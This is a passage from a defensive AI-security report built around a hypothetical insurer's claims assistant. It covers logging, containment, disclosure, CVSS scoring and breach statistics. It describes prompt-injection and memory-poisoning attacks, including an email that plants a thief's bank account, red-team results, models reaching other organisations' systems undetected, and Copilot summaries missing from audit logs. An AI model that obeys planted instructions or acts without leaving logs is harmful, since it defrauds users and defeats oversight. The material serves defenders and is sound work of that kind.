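The insurer's team should record who supplied each document, how and when it arrived, and who approved it. Notes that the assistant writes should list the passages they drew on. The search program can then restrict searches about company rules to a folder that only two named editors can change, which would have kept the repair firm's document out of the answers. A new rule may take a day longer to reach staff because an editor has to check it first.

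The search program has to enforce this restriction. Labeling text for the model as trusted or untrusted is a much weaker defense, as the adaptive attacks on Spotlighting showed.

The search program should also check permissions each time it retrieves a passage. An archive's index contains copies of documents and may also contain a copy of their access rights. If a manager restricts access to a folder on Tuesday but the index doesn't update its copy of the rights until Sunday, staff who lost access can still find the folder's contents for five days. Checking the current rights makes each search slower. The check must happen before the passage reaches the model, because a model told to withhold something may reveal it anyway.

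Developers should search every system prompt for passwords, keys, customers' details and approval rules. They should replace any key they find as well as removing it from the prompt. Ordinary software should then control what a user may see or do.

Each saved memory should show its text, its date and the conversation it came from. Staff need to be able to delete the memories saved in their own accounts, and the security team needs a way to find and erase a false one across all accounts. The insurer might also set memories to expire after 90 days. Staff would have to repeat their preferences a few times a year, but a planted recommendation would not last indefinitely.

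Finally, the team can test these controls with marker documents, each containing an invented word that appears nowhere else. To test permissions, they put a marker document in the personnel folder and ask about that document from a claims clerk's account. If the assistant's answer includes the word, the permission check has failed.

To test for poisoning, the team uploads a document containing a marker through the repair firms' route. The marker could be an invented form for burst pipes called "Quillmark 7". If the assistant mentions the form when a tester asks about company rules, outsiders can add to the insurer's guidance. The team should then delete the document and ask again a day later. If the answer still mentions the form, a copy survives in the index, a ticket note or the assistant's stored memory. The form must not affect real claims, and the team should keep a list of its markers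 outside the archive so that it can remove them all.

A marker can also test whether a fine-tuned model leaks its training data. The team can add an invented customer's letter to the training examples and later try to make the model repeat it. If the model does, it may repeat real letters too. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the real letters are safe, because another question might have worked.

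Testing a supplier's separation between customers is harder. The insurer can put a marker in one account and ask about it from another, which would reveal a careless mix-up. That test would not have found the ChatGPT channel, because Check Point had to know about the shared package service and write to it deliberately.

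## Detecting and containing an AI incident

An attack on the insurer's assistant may leave none of the signs that security teams usually look for. Suppose a thief emails the claims mailbox on Monday, and the email leads the assistant to save to its memory that a repair firm, Harrow Plumbing, has a new bank account. On Thursday a clerk handles a genuine Harrow invoice for £1,840. The assistant prepares a payment to the thief's account, and the clerk approves it without comparing the account numbers.

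Each step looked like normal work. The assistant used its own valid account, so there were no failed logins. It called a payment tool that the insurer had approved, and no unfamiliar program ran. The harmful instruction was a polite sentence about new bank details, and honest firms send similar messages. The theft happened three days after the email, in a different conversation.

AI incidents can stay hidden for a long time. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models got into other organisations' live systems, and that one case went undetected for months.

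### What to log

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to identify what a company must record to explain an attack on an agent. An agent's mistake can build up over many steps, so a record of the last question and answer is rarely enough. The insurer would need at least the following:

| Record | What it would show in the Harrow case |
|---|---|
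| Origin of each text in the context | Thursday's account number came from memory, not from the invoice |
| Identifiers and versions of retrieved documents | Which invoice and policy the model received |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results | The exact account number sent to the payment tool |
| Account used, and the person it worked for | The assistant's account, and the clerk who started the task |
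| Approvals | Who approved the payment, when, and what the screen displayed |
| Model version and system prompt | Whether an upgrade or new instruction came before the error |
| Memory changes | The text of the note, and the email the assistant was reading when it saved it |

Every record from one task needs the same task number, and the machines need synchronised clocks. Otherwise the team may not be able to tell whether the assistant read an email before or after it saved a note.

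The program should save these records while the assistant works, because the context may disappear when the task ends. Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number instead of a copy for documents the assistant can't change. Anything the assistant can rewrite, such as its memory, needs a full copy.

The log also needs protection from the assistant. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, most agents log to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The insurer should send log entries to a separate system where the assistant's account can add records but can't change or delete them.

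Log storage is cheap. If each of the 200,000 daily items produces 50 kilobytes of log, the total is 10 gigabytes a day, or about 1.8 terabytes in six months. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, that costs about $40 a month. An agent that takes many steps may need ten times the space, because its context grows with each step.

Privacy is a bigger concern. A full log contains a second copy of customers' medical letters and bank details, and everything staff asked. The insurer could remove passwords before saving an entry, require two people to open the full text, and delete that text after 90 days. It could keep identifiers, tool calls and memory changes for longer. If someone then discovered a planted memory in month five, the team could still trace it to an email, but could read the email only if the mailbox had kept it.

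### Nine real alerts among 200 false ones

Suppose 10 of the day's 200,000 items are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. It produces 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of its alerts are real. Checking them all at ten minutes each takes about 35 hours a day, which is full-time work for about five people. Analysts will probably start closing alerts unread because so few are real.

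Raising detection to 99% increases the share of alerts that are real to only 4.7%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% instead raises that share to 31%, because almost all the items are harmless. But a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks. If detection fell to 70%, 7 of 27 alerts would be real, and three attacks a day would pass without an alert.

The insurer will get further by watching what the assistant does. There are far fewer risky actions than items of text, and ordinary software can check them against fixed rules. It could raise an alert when the assistant:

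- prepares a payment to an account that isn't on the policy or in the register of repair firms
- opens files from a claim unrelated to its task
- contacts a web address it has never used before
- saves a bank account number to memory while reading outside email

The last rule would have caught the Harrow attack on Monday, before any money moved.

Suppose the assistant takes 2,000 such sensitive actions a day, and the rules wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, producing two false alerts. If five of the ten attacks reach a sensitive action and the rules catch four of them, then four of the six alerts are real. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, about 17% of alerts would be real. The team should measure its own rates during a few weeks of normal work before relying on either figure.

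The team can also add a decoy file for an invented customer, which no genuine task needs, and raise an alert whenever the assistant opens it. Badly worded searches will cause some false alarms, but these should be rare.

These rules won't detect an attack that only changes a sentence in a claim summary, or a thief whose attempts have all failed so far. The text detector is therefore still useful for ranking alerts, because an odd payment deserves attention sooner if the detector also flagged an email in the same task. The team can also group text alerts by sender, so that 40 flagged emails from one address become one case.

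The insurer might want an AI system to investigate the alerts. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on disk copies from ten compromised cloud servers, along with alerts from a security product. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts exposed but struggled to find intrusions that triggered no alerts. None found and repaired every problem on even one server. An AI investigator may therefore save time on the 209 alerts, but a clean report from it wouldn't prove that nothing else happened. It should also have no tools that change anything, because it will be reading text written by the attacker.

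### Containing the damage

Once the team suspects an attack, it should work through six steps. If money has gone out, someone should call the bank during the first step, because a payment is much easier to recover in the first hours.

1. Stop the agent. The team pauses it and any other agents it has started, and freezes the queues of payments and messages waiting to go out. Pausing is better than deleting, because the running program may hold evidence that exists nowhere else.
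2. Revoke its tokens. This includes refresh tokens and any keys the agent could read, as after the LiteLLM attacks.
3. Quarantine memory and documents. The team copies the assistant's memory and the suspect documents, then blocks the assistant from reading the originals.
4. Preserve the logs. Someone switches off automatic deletion, exports the relevant records and asks suppliers to keep theirs.
5. Find what the agent reached. The team lists every file it opened, every message it sent and every record it changed, including files that never appeared in an answer.
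6. Notify those affected. These may be customers, business partners, the insurer's own staff and regulators.

*The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) gives similar advice and also recommends keeping a timeline and a record of decisions. The insurer can later use the record to explain to a regulator why it waited until Friday to tell anyone about the incident.

Good logs greatly reduce the work in the fifth step. If they show that the assistant opened 12 claims for the attacker, the insurer can contact 12 customers. Without those logs, the insurer may have to assume that the attacker saw everything the token could open, which might be the whole archive of 300,000 files.

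Stopping the assistant also stops its useful work, so the claims department needs a manual procedure for the day. The person on duty needs authority to use the switch without waiting for a director. A practice run on a copy of the assistant, with a harmless planted memory, will show how long the shutdown and the manual procedure take.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) proposes automating part of the response. The system checks an agent's recent context and surroundings for signs of an incident, guides the agent to contain the damage with its own tools, and writes a rule to block similar events. This seems well suited to accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder. It is riskier when an attacker has influenced the agent, because the repair depends on that same agent. The insurer's stop switch should therefore work without the model's cooperation.

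### Where a standard response plan fails

A response plan written for ordinary software often ends with a restart from a clean copy. In the Harrow case, the restarted assistant would load its saved memory, including the thief's account number, and prepare the next payment to that account. The team has to remove the saved note before restarting. It also has to put Monday's email out of the assistant's reach, or the assistant may read it and save the note again.

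Backups cause a similar problem. If an attacker planted a note on Monday, restoring Tuesday's backup brings the note back. The team needs to either restore a copy from before the attack or repeat the clean-up after restoring.

Investigators also like to reproduce a fault, but a failed replay doesn't rule out an email as the cause. The same email may work once and then fail five times, because the model's answers vary and the supplier may have changed the model since. Asking the assistant why it paid the wrong account won't settle the matter either. The model will produce a plausible explanation, but the team can establish which text it received and which tool call it made only from the records.

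### Evidence that only the supplier has

A company that rents its assistant from a supplier may be unable to carry out some of these steps. When the supplier repairs a flaw on its own servers, the customer has no update to install and no old version to examine. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak this way, it told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected, but they had little means of checking that.

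Sometimes the audit log is wrong. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its summary. An employee about to join a competitor could have read files this way without leaving the usual record, and other employees could have created the same gap by accident.

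Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August. It did not assign a CVE and told him it had no plans to inform customers. It said that CVEs are for cases where customers have to act, and this repair was automatic. That reasoning makes sense for installing updates, but a company that had used the log to clear a suspect, or to show a regulator who had opened medical files, still needed to know that its old records might be incomplete.

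Korman found the gap because he was testing whether Copilot's actions appeared in the log. The insurer can run the same test each month by asking Copilot for a summary of a dummy file, a translation of it, and an answer about it without a link, then checking that the log has three entries. This takes a few minutes and would probably have exposed the gap.

The rest has to go into the contract. The insurer should ask for logs it can export, a minimum period for keeping them, and the dates of model changes. It should also ask for notice of any repaired flaw that could have exposed its data or damaged its logs, including when the flaw was introduced and when it was fixed. A large supplier may refuse to change its standard terms. The insurer can then keep its most sensitive files away from that assistant, but staff will have to search them by hand.

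### Reporting duties in the EU and the US

The main reporting laws apply whether or not an attack involved AI. The hypothetical insurer is British, so in the UK it must report a breach of personal data to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If it also had a subsidiary in France and shares listed in New York, the duties in the table could apply too, except those under NIS2, which covers other sectors.

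| Rule | In force since | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | May 2018 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU, for financial firms | January 2025 | A major computer-related incident | First notice 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware |
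| NIS2 Directive, EU, for sectors such as energy, health and transport | National laws, due by October 2024 | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05, US, for listed companies | December 2023 | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company judges it material |

One stolen payment of £1,840 would probably trigger none of these. If the assistant had also sent 12 customers' medical letters to the thief, the GDPR deadline would apply, and the insurer would probably have to tell those customers. A single incident can require several reports in the EU (White & Case, 2026), and regulators in different countries may open separate proceedings about it.

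If an incident is material to investors, the American form must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. A joint petition asks the SEC, the US markets regulator, to rescind the rule, but Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* still listed this reporting duty in September 2026, along with a 72-hour one for cleared defence contractors. US states also have their own breach laws.

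The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that this requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, but only harm triggers it, so a break-in that harms nobody does not have to be reported under the Act. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. They include keeping logs for at least six months, which may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. An assistant for home insurance claims is probably not high-risk, since the Act's entry for insurance covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance.

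EU governments want to extend the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Both changes were still pending in November 2026, so it would be a mistake to plan as if they were law. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, but talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

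The US law CIRCIA will require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027 and cover financial services.

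The insurer will rarely finish its investigation within 72 hours. The GDPR allows it to report in stages, so it can send what it knows on the third day and add the list of opened files when the team has it.

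## How researchers find, report and rate these weaknesses

The insurer can test its own assistant, but it will hear about most weaknesses from outsiders. The outsiders' figures are hard to compare because each research method measures something different.

| Method | Question it answers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming of one product | Can a skilled attacker make this system do harm? | How often that would happen, or that no other way exists |
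| Public competition | Which attacks can a crowd find, and which models resist best? | The risk in an ordinary deployment |
| Automated benchmark | How do models compare on the same attacks? | Resistance to attacks that aren't in the benchmark |
| Internet scan | How many systems can strangers reach? | Whether anyone has broken in |
| Decoy server | What are attackers trying at the moment? | How often they succeed against real companies |
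| Study of real incidents | What has already gone wrong? | Incidents that nobody noticed or reported |

### Attacking one product

In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published its lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. It advises testers to start from what a product can do and where people use it. It also found that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics, because simple methods often work. The team distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking because red teamers look for harms specific to one product, which a standard test may not include.

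OpenAI has automated part of this work with GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a trial against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of one item to $0.50, got the agent to list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards are in testing. The trial proved that these attacks were possible, but it covered only one machine, so it doesn't establish how often they would succeed elsewhere.

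### A competition with 272,000 attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest large agent-attack competition with published results. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 invented scenarios. In one, they had to use a fake marketing email to make a mail assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

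In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the same data, at least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count, or 35%. The 35% is more relevant than the 0.5% if the attacker is a crowd that keeps trying instead of a stranger who tries once. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas.

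The rules made the attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks in a single turn. The competition didn't test attackers who adapt over several turns, and they might succeed more often. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and their developers have since released newer models.

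Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also launched a contest against agent software that companies use, which should give a better idea of real deployments. The report comes from Reflection, one of the contest's sponsors.

### Benchmarks and repeated attacks

A benchmark runs the same attacks on every model, so it is easy to repeat after each upgrade. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes a test on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Researchers trained small models to resist prompt injection, and ready-made attacks then succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had selected as weak spots.

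The same researchers doubt that a large number of successful attacks means a thorough test. One automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and then tried new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy on 11. The test is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. They attribute this to the tools rewording tricks that had already worked. If a supplier tells the insurer that it has tested a product against thousands of attacks, the insurer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

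Benchmarks can also give very different figures for the same model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but attacks in PromptArmor's benchmark succeeded against it in 33.3% of cases. Both figures may be correct, because the tests differed. OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks and counted single attempts. PromptArmor hid its attacks in office tasks and probably allowed several attempts at each. The insurer's assistant reads outside mail, so PromptArmor's test is closer to its situation.

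### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Internet scans count real systems, but only from the outside. For example, Censys couldn't tell how many of the exposed Langflow servers it found were vulnerable, because many didn't show their version.

Decoy servers record real attackers who search the whole internet for easy targets. Most of the sessions on GreyNoise's decoys, for example, were reconnaissance. Decoys would not record a thief who had chosen the insurer as a target, because the thief would write to its claims mailbox instead.

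Studies of real incidents depend on what people report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, analysed 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, to which journalists, users and researchers submit cases. Suppliers and academics concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, but most of the incidents involved harmful or false content. Technical attacks may be more common than the entries suggest, because anyone can see an offensive chatbot answer, while a theft of claims files may never become public.

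### Which model did they test?

Published research often has weaknesses that limit how far a buyer can rely on it. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common pitfalls, such as letting test questions leak into training data, cutting off long inputs, and using a model's own judgements as correct answers without checking them. Every paper had at least one pitfall, in full or in part, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. A pitfall doesn't necessarily make a result wrong, but it is a reason to doubt the result.

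One of the two pitfalls that matter most to someone buying an AI system is model ambiguity, where a paper doesn't identify the exact model tested. It was fully present in 73.6% of the papers, and none of them mentioned it. To measure its effect, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret to keep and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version. Attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another, so if a report names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers can't tell which rate applies.

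Open models vary too, because people compress them to save memory (quantization). With two packages of the same small model, both compressed to 4 bits per number, the success rates were 15.5% and 58.2%. If the insurer runs a compressed model on its own server, it learns little from a test of the original.

The other pitfall is the surrogate fallacy, which means applying a result to models that nobody tested. It affected 47.2% of the papers. For example, a company might test its filter on a small free model and then claim that the filter protects the much larger model in the insurer's assistant. Such claims can be very misleading. In the Gray Swan competition, none of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

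The insurer should therefore ask for the exact model version, its settings and the test date, and check that they match what it will run. The insurer will need a new test when the supplier changes the model, though some suppliers may not agree to announce changes.

### From a private report to a public record

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the supplier. The supplier tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it counts as a vulnerability and, if so, repairs it. Then the supplier or another authorised body publishes a CVE record, and the researcher publishes the details.

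SearchLeak, the Copilot flaw that needed one click on a Microsoft link, followed this route. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that the CVE number was reserved on 30 April 2026. This suggests that Microsoft had accepted the report by then, although companies sometimes reserve numbers in batches. Microsoft published the entry on 4 June, and the details were reported on 15 June. The process can take much longer. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported a similar flaw in the consumer version of Copilot in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

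Of the 264 AI suppliers that Piao and colleagues studied, 36% had no public channel for vulnerability reports, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised researchers legal protection, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Before signing a contract, the insurer can check in a few minutes whether a supplier accepts reports and makes that promise.

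AI flaws also fit badly into a process designed for ordinary software. A supplier expects to reproduce a bug by following the researcher's steps, but an AI attack may work only some of the time. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, and many failed against the same model on which they had worked before. A supplier that tries such an attack once may wrongly conclude there is no problem. A useful report therefore names the model version and states how often the attack worked, such as in 7 of 20 attempts.

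It can also be unclear what needs repair. In SearchLeak, the model followed instructions in a link, a safeguard acted too late and Bing passed on the data. Microsoft could stop this theft by repairing the safeguard or Bing, but the model would still follow planted instructions. Microsoft Security Response Center's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise special characters in a command. That category suits SQL injection, which has a reliable remedy, but an ordinary English sentence contains no special characters to neutralise.

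Suppliers often repair hosted products without telling customers, partly because of a 2019 rule. Microsoft Security Response Center's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the rule allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if customers or others had to act to resolve it. In June 2024 Microsoft promised to publish CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025). The promise didn't cover the gap in Copilot's audit log because Microsoft had rated it only "important".

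### When the supplier says it isn't a flaw

A supplier may also accept that a behaviour exists but refuse to treat it as a vulnerability. Anyscale, for example, doesn't count Ray's missing login as a flaw, arguing that Ray's purpose is to run submitted code and that owners are responsible for keeping strangers out. The argument is consistent, but attackers still took over some owners' clusters.

Other refusals follow general rules. Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems, in a copy from November 2024, lists extraction of a system prompt as "Not in scope". The guide doesn't explain why, but Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP's advice that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". On that view, the mistake is putting a secret there. If a fraudster extracts the insurer's claims-approval rules from a Copilot prompt, the insurer shouldn't expect Microsoft to treat the extraction as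 a vulnerability.

Suppliers differ on which AI flaws they accept reports about. Among the policies Piao and colleagues examined that addressed prompt injection, 71% accepted reports of it. The equivalent figures were 27% for jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) and 17% for false statements by a model. Suppliers have a reasonable case for excluding false statements, since every model makes them and no patch removes them all. The insurer still has to deal with those that matter to it, such as a wrong repair date.

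### Why SearchLeak has two scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses a fixed set of questions to score a flaw from 0 to 10. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, but The Next Web says both gave it 6.5. However, the change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page that tracks the public entry, shows a second rating added on 8 June.

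The two ratings differ in one answer, whether the victim has to do anything. For a flaw of this type, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact part is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60, because an attacker could read confidential data but not change it or shut anything down. The exploitability part multiplies 8.22 by a factor for each condition of the attack:

| | Microsoft | NVD |
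|---|---|---|
| Attack works over a network | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Attack isn't complex | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Attacker needs no account | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Victim must act | Yes: 0.62 | No: 0.85 |
| Exploitability | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Exploitability plus impact | 6.43 | 7.48 |
| Published score | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Microsoft's answer looks correct, because the victim had to click a link. But that answer alone raises the flaw's CVSS rating from "medium" to "high".

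Microsoft also labelled SearchLeak "critical" on its own scale. Its severity guide for AI systems reserves that label for data theft that needs no click and rates theft after one or more clicks as "important". Microsoft describes the guide as guidelines and can depart from them. It did so for SearchLeak and for another Copilot flaw, both of which required user interaction. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists the other flaw as critical with a score of only 5.3.

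The label matters because Microsoft has promised to publish CVEs for critical cloud flaws. If Microsoft had followed its guide and called SearchLeak "important", that promise wouldn't have required it to publish one.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* also lists an estimated 0.5% chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days. Such estimates help a company decide which updates to install first, but Microsoft had already fixed this flaw. The insurer would want to know how long the flaw had existed and whether anyone had used it on the insurer's data, which none of these ratings can show.

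CVSS is less suitable for some other AI failures. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* argues that companies should rate harmful or misleading answers by the damage they could do to the particular customer. Intigriti runs bug-bounty programmes, which pay researchers for reports, but its point is reasonable. The insurer might rate an incorrect inspection rule as serious and a rude reply as minor, but CVSS has no good way to distinguish them.

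### Checklists of weaknesses and attacks

Security teams can use OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS to check for things they have missed. OWASP ranks weaknesses in applications and agents, such as prompt injection and leaked credentials. ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques, from their first research on a target to the final theft, illustrated with case studies. It grew out of a classification of attacks on machine learning that MITRE made with Microsoft and others.

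A developer designing the insurer's assistant would probably find OWASP's lists easier to use than ATLAS. After reading them, the developer would know to ask whether outside text could change the assistant's memory. ATLAS is more useful to the people who monitor the assistant. They could list each step of the attack in which a thief planted a false bank account for Harrow Plumbing, from the first email to the payment, and check which log would record it.

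Neither one measures how likely an attack on the insurer is, what it would cost or whether the insurer's controls work. A team could tick off prompt injection because it had installed a detector, even if an attacker could get past it by rewording emails. A weakness's position on an OWASP list doesn't show how often it causes incidents either, since prompt injection ranked first in August despite few recorded cases. Gray Swan's *Latest News* warned the same month about sellers who present "framework coverage" as "protection". Gray Swan sells AI security, but an insurer comparing products should still take the warning seriously.

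### Research by companies that sell the remedy

Security companies publish much of this research, and at Gray Swan research and sales are closely connected. According to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, the company uses data from its competitions to train two products, an automated attacker and a filter. It recently raised $40 million, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Staff of these three customers also co-wrote the competition paper, which ranks their companies' models.

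Gray Swan has some safeguards in place. It gave the full competition data to government institutes in the UK and the US, and published the test software so that others can run their own attacks. In December it launched a public tracker of AI risks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a policy on conflicts of interest. These are the company's own assurances, and AI developers sponsored the competition.

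The choice of figure can matter as much as the data. The published summary of a talk by Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives a 100% attack success rate for an earlier Gray Swan competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports just over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks, or about 3%. The 100% presumably means that participants eventually broke every agent, which is worrying, but a reader could easily think it means that every attack works.

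Commercial interest also affects which products researchers examine. A flaw in Copilot or ChatGPT attracts far more press coverage than one in a small supplier's claims software, so companies that want publicity have good reason to study the famous products. If the insurer finds no published flaws in a niche product, the most likely explanation may be that nobody has looked for them.

Prize contests are another form of publicity. TechRadar reports that Cato Networks will pay $10,000 to each of the first three people who get past its new protection for AI agents (*This security company is offering $10,000 to anyone able to hack its*). The contest may uncover flaws for Cato to fix. But if nobody wins, a buyer would still need to know how many people tried, how skilled they were and how long they spent to judge the protection. Even if three people win, buyers couldn't calculate a success rate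 unless Cato published the number of failed attempts.

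## How often AI deployments are breached, and through what

The insurer's directors want to know how likely someone is to breach their AI systems this year. Surveys published in 2026 report AI incidents at 21% to 78% of organisations, but none of these figures is that probability.

The most detailed survey is the annual Cost of a Data Breach study, which the research firm Ponemon Institute carries out for IBM. IBM sells security software, including tools for the problems the study highlights.

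### Who IBM's study covers

The latest edition of IBM's study covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), which examines the study in detail, puts the share at 21%, up from 13% a year earlier.

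The study included only organisations that had been breached, so the 21% can't be applied to companies in general. If 10% of companies like the insurer were breached in a year, and 21% of those breaches involved an attack on AI, about 2% of all such companies would have a breach involving AI that year.

The 10% is invented. A better figure would have to come from a survey that also covers businesses with no breach, such as the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, and it would need to use IBM's definition of a breach. The breaches in IBM's study each exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), so the theft of one £1,840 payment from the insurer would not be among them.

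Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement, not at random, so a margin of error can't be calculated. It believes they have better security programmes than most. Staff described their own employers' failures in 3,558 interviews, and Ponemon estimated the costs without using financial records.

The rise from 13% to 21%, or from about 78 organisations to 126, is too large to be chance if the samples were random, but it doesn't show that AI systems became easier to attack. More companies now have AI systems to breach, and each year's study covers different companies. The categories also seem to have changed, since the incident types in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) don't include badly configured cloud services, which tied for the most common type in 2026.

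### Incident types and their costs

In 2025, IBM's respondents could name more than one type of incident. In 2026, the two most common types were cloud misconfigurations and compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces that let programs use each other).

| Type of AI incident | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | Average breach cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised application, API or plug-in | 30% | 27% | $4.37 million |
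| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | Not listed | 27% | $5.25 million |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data) | 24% | Below 27% | $6.07 million |
| Model evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it) | 21% | Below 27% | $4.72 million |
| Prompt injection | 17% | Below 27% | $5.89 million |
| Data poisoning | 15% | Below 27% | Below $5.25 million |
| Malicious model | Not listed | Below 27% | $4.94 million |

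The average costs are based on very few cases, since even the most common types affected only about 34 organisations each. If 20 organisations reported prompt injection, a single breach that cost $20 million more than the others would raise the average by $1 million, so the insurer can't conclude from these figures that model inversion is a more expensive problem than prompt injection.

What respondents meant by these terms is also unclear. The 17% who reported prompt injection in 2025 amount to about 13 organisations, yet in May 2026 Darktrace put the number of publicly confirmed victims worldwide at a handful. The difference may arise because most victims keep quiet, or because some respondents used "prompt injection" for any unwanted chatbot behaviour. IBM's respondents are anonymous, so outsiders can't check.

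### What the 92% can bear

In IBM's study, 92% of the organisations that had an AI incident lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. These controls include multi-factor login and role-based access, which limits what people can open according to their job. The figure alone can't show whether the controls help prevent incidents, because organisations that had no incident may have lacked them just as often.

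Emerging Europe reports that 40% of the whole sample applied access controls to AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Had an AI incident | All organisations | Share with an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without access controls | 116 | 361 | 32% |
| With access controls | 10 | 241 | 4% |

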